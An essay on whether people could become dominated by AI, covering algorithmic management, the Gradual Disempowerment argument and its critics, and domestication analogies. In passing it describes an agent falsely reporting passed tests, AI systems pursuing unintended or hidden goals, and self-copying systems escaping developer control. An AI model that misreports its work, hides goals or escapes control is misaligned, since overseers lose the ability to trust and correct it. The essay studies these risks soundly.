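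An AI agent could hold power over workers where software gives the orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouses and delivery firms in which algorithms assign work and penalise slow workers by cutting their hours or dismissing them. The workers usually can't contest these decisions. But if the company can readily change the algorithm's targets, the company is in charge and the algorithm is its instrument.

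It would be different if the managers could no longer revise the goals. Suppose they overrule 50 of the system's 1,000 decisions in January and only 5 in December. The system may have improved, or the managers may have stopped checking. The company could find out by slipping in some plainly wrong decisions and counting how many the managers catch. If they approve nearly all of them, the company still has the authority to set its workers' goals but has stopped using it. If the managers also couldn't run the warehouse without the system, the AI would be the superior party in practice.

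An AI agent could also influence a programmer without giving orders. Pettit counts removing, replacing or misrepresenting someone's options as interference. If an agent wrongly reports that its code passed a test, the programmer may release software she would have held back. An honest error of this kind isn't domination, because it isn't an act of will. A coding agent arguably meets Pettit's definition of an agent, but to dominate the programmer it would also have to know that it has the power to interfere, and whether it knows this is much less clear. Either way, a programmer who can still read the code is better protected.

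### Institutions that no longer need people's work

Workers have often been able to improve their terms because employers and governments needed their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove this leverage from almost everyone, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but institutions also serve people because they need people to function. A government that needs educated workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so firms earn most of their money by selling people things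 they want. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers to spread them, which has limited the damage they could do.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work. A general strike would threaten most of its budget. If AI companies later provide 90% of the revenue and workers only 10%, the same strike would threaten a tenth of the budget. People might still have the same right to vote, but the government would have much less to lose by ignoring them.

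Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push institutions in this direction. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose customers to one that doesn't. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes replacement more likely. Losses in one area then make it harder for people to protect themselves in another. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on influencing laws and public opinion, so voters find it harder to get laws passed that would protect their jobs.

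Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways the process could end. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps living on dividends or a basic income, but control a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities such as land and energy because AI systems outbid them. The paper compares their position to that of cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the system that feeds them. Making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the designers' companies and governments would be under the same pressures.

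Being needed helps people only if they can withhold what others need. Roman slave owners needed their slaves' work but dominated them completely, and slaves who tried to withhold it risked death. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have often treated people terribly, but they argue that a society that fails to meet basic human needs eventually collapses. Institutions' need for people's work is then best understood as a limit on how badly they can treat people as a whole, and losing that limit would still be serious.

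#### Critics and later work

Jedlička's main objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is that people in this story hardly fight back. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens disempowerment but omit feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and sometimes reverse a trend. They may also act on what they expect, as when customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

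This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of smooth decline, but it's less convincing as a charge that Kulveit and colleagues forgot about resistance. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and reply that economic, political and cultural pressures would weaken each attempt. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely but doesn't show that it would succeed. Its success depends heavily on timing. In the tax example, a strike is a strong threat while workers supply 80 units of revenue and a weak one when they supply 10, so a movement that waits until most jobs have gone may start too late.

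*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic part of the argument as a chain of events. AI becomes capable enough for widespread use, displaces people from jobs, and leaves them unable to pay for basic needs. The paper concludes that much of the effort to reduce this risk would have to come late in the chain, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. A basic income could keep people who lose their jobs from going hungry. It would do less about relative disempowerment, since people who live on payments from a government that no longer needs them depend on its continued goodwill.

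Mohseni raises the possibility that the people who control AI might no longer need everyone else's work. In that case, republican philosophers could easily identify who dominates. This is harder when each firm and government is only responding to the others, because workers might then lose control over their lives without any single party having taken it.

### Fused and governed at once

The fusion and subordination readings can both be true of the same relationship. The two microbes that joined to form the complex cell became parts of one individual, but as Rainey points out, they don't control it equally. The nucleus, which came from one microbe, controls the mitochondria, which came from the other.

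Nearly all complex cells need their mitochondria, but that didn't give mitochondria control of the cell. Control didn't depend on who started the partnership either. Rainey argues that if people and AI ever became one evolutionary individual, the fact that people had made the AI wouldn't affect selection. Control would go to whichever part was best placed to coordinate the whole, and people could end up in the position of the mitochondria. The parts have lost autonomy in every known transition of this kind.

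One partner can also govern another without the two fusing into one individual. A farmer, for example, decides which domesticated sheep breed, what they eat and when they die.

| | Neither partner governs the other | One partner governs the other |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate** | Wild bees and the flowers they pollinate; a programmer and a future AI agent that could each turn down a project | A farmer and her sheep; a provider and today's AI agents |
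| **Fused** | Two equal partners in a firm that acts as one agent; a freelancer and an AI agent whose shared aims bind them both | The cell nucleus and mitochondria; a company that acts as one agent while its AI system selects and trains the staff |

The examples in the bottom row are fused in different ways. The nucleus and mitochondria reproduce together, while the partners in a firm only pursue goals together. Ordinary companies already combine shared goals with control, since employees can be parts of a group agent, in List and Pettit's sense, while a few executives decide what the group does and who stays in it.

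People can be subordinate to a group they belong to, because they have a view of how it treats them and can disagree with its goals. The objection that a part can't be subordinate to its whole makes sense for hands and mitochondria, which have no such view. If a programmer's company becomes a single agent with its AI system, we can still ask whether she can change that agent's goals, and what happens if she refuses to pursue them.

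Some philosophers of domination point out that people can absorb the values of those who control them, so her saying that she is content isn't enough to show that she is free. It would be better to check whether she could change her mind and act on it. Her contentment would be more convincing evidence of freedom if she could leave with her skills and savings intact.

### Whether AI is the subordinate partner

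The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to stay subordinate to people however intelligent it becomes, because people set its goals. Mohseni discusses this view and cites Boudry and Friederich (2025) on the similarity between AI development and domestication.

Both views fit today's AI agents well. A provider sets an agent's goals through training and instructions, can replace it with a newer model, and decides how to train its successors. If an agent refuses a task the provider wants done, the provider can retrain it. The provider is therefore the agent's superior by the same four signs that made the employer the programmer's superior. Greater intelligence alone doesn't change this, because the agent still depends on the provider.

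The comparison holds only while developers control which systems spread. In their dispute with Boudry, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that AI systems able to copy themselves might escape that control. Setting an AI system's goals may also be harder than LeCun's argument implies. Mohseni cites experiments in which AI systems acted as if pursuing goals their developers hadn't intended. If more capable systems became better at hiding such goals, developers would find it harder to know which systems to retire.

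Even an AI system that pursues exactly the goals it was given can make people worse off. A company might tell its AI agents to raise profits, and they might do so by taking over its workers' jobs. Every agent would be obeying a person, yet people could still lose influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Domestication also offers little reassurance to the partner in the animal's position. American farmers once found horses and mules useful enough to keep millions of them, but most of that population disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Mohseni observes that very unequal partnerships tend to last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. People who remained AI's partners for the second reason would be living like domestic animals.

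AI agents today are much closer to that position than people are, but a programmer isn't free just because someone else controls her agent. She may choose its tasks, but the provider decides which ones it will accept, and her employer decides whether she can refuse to use it.
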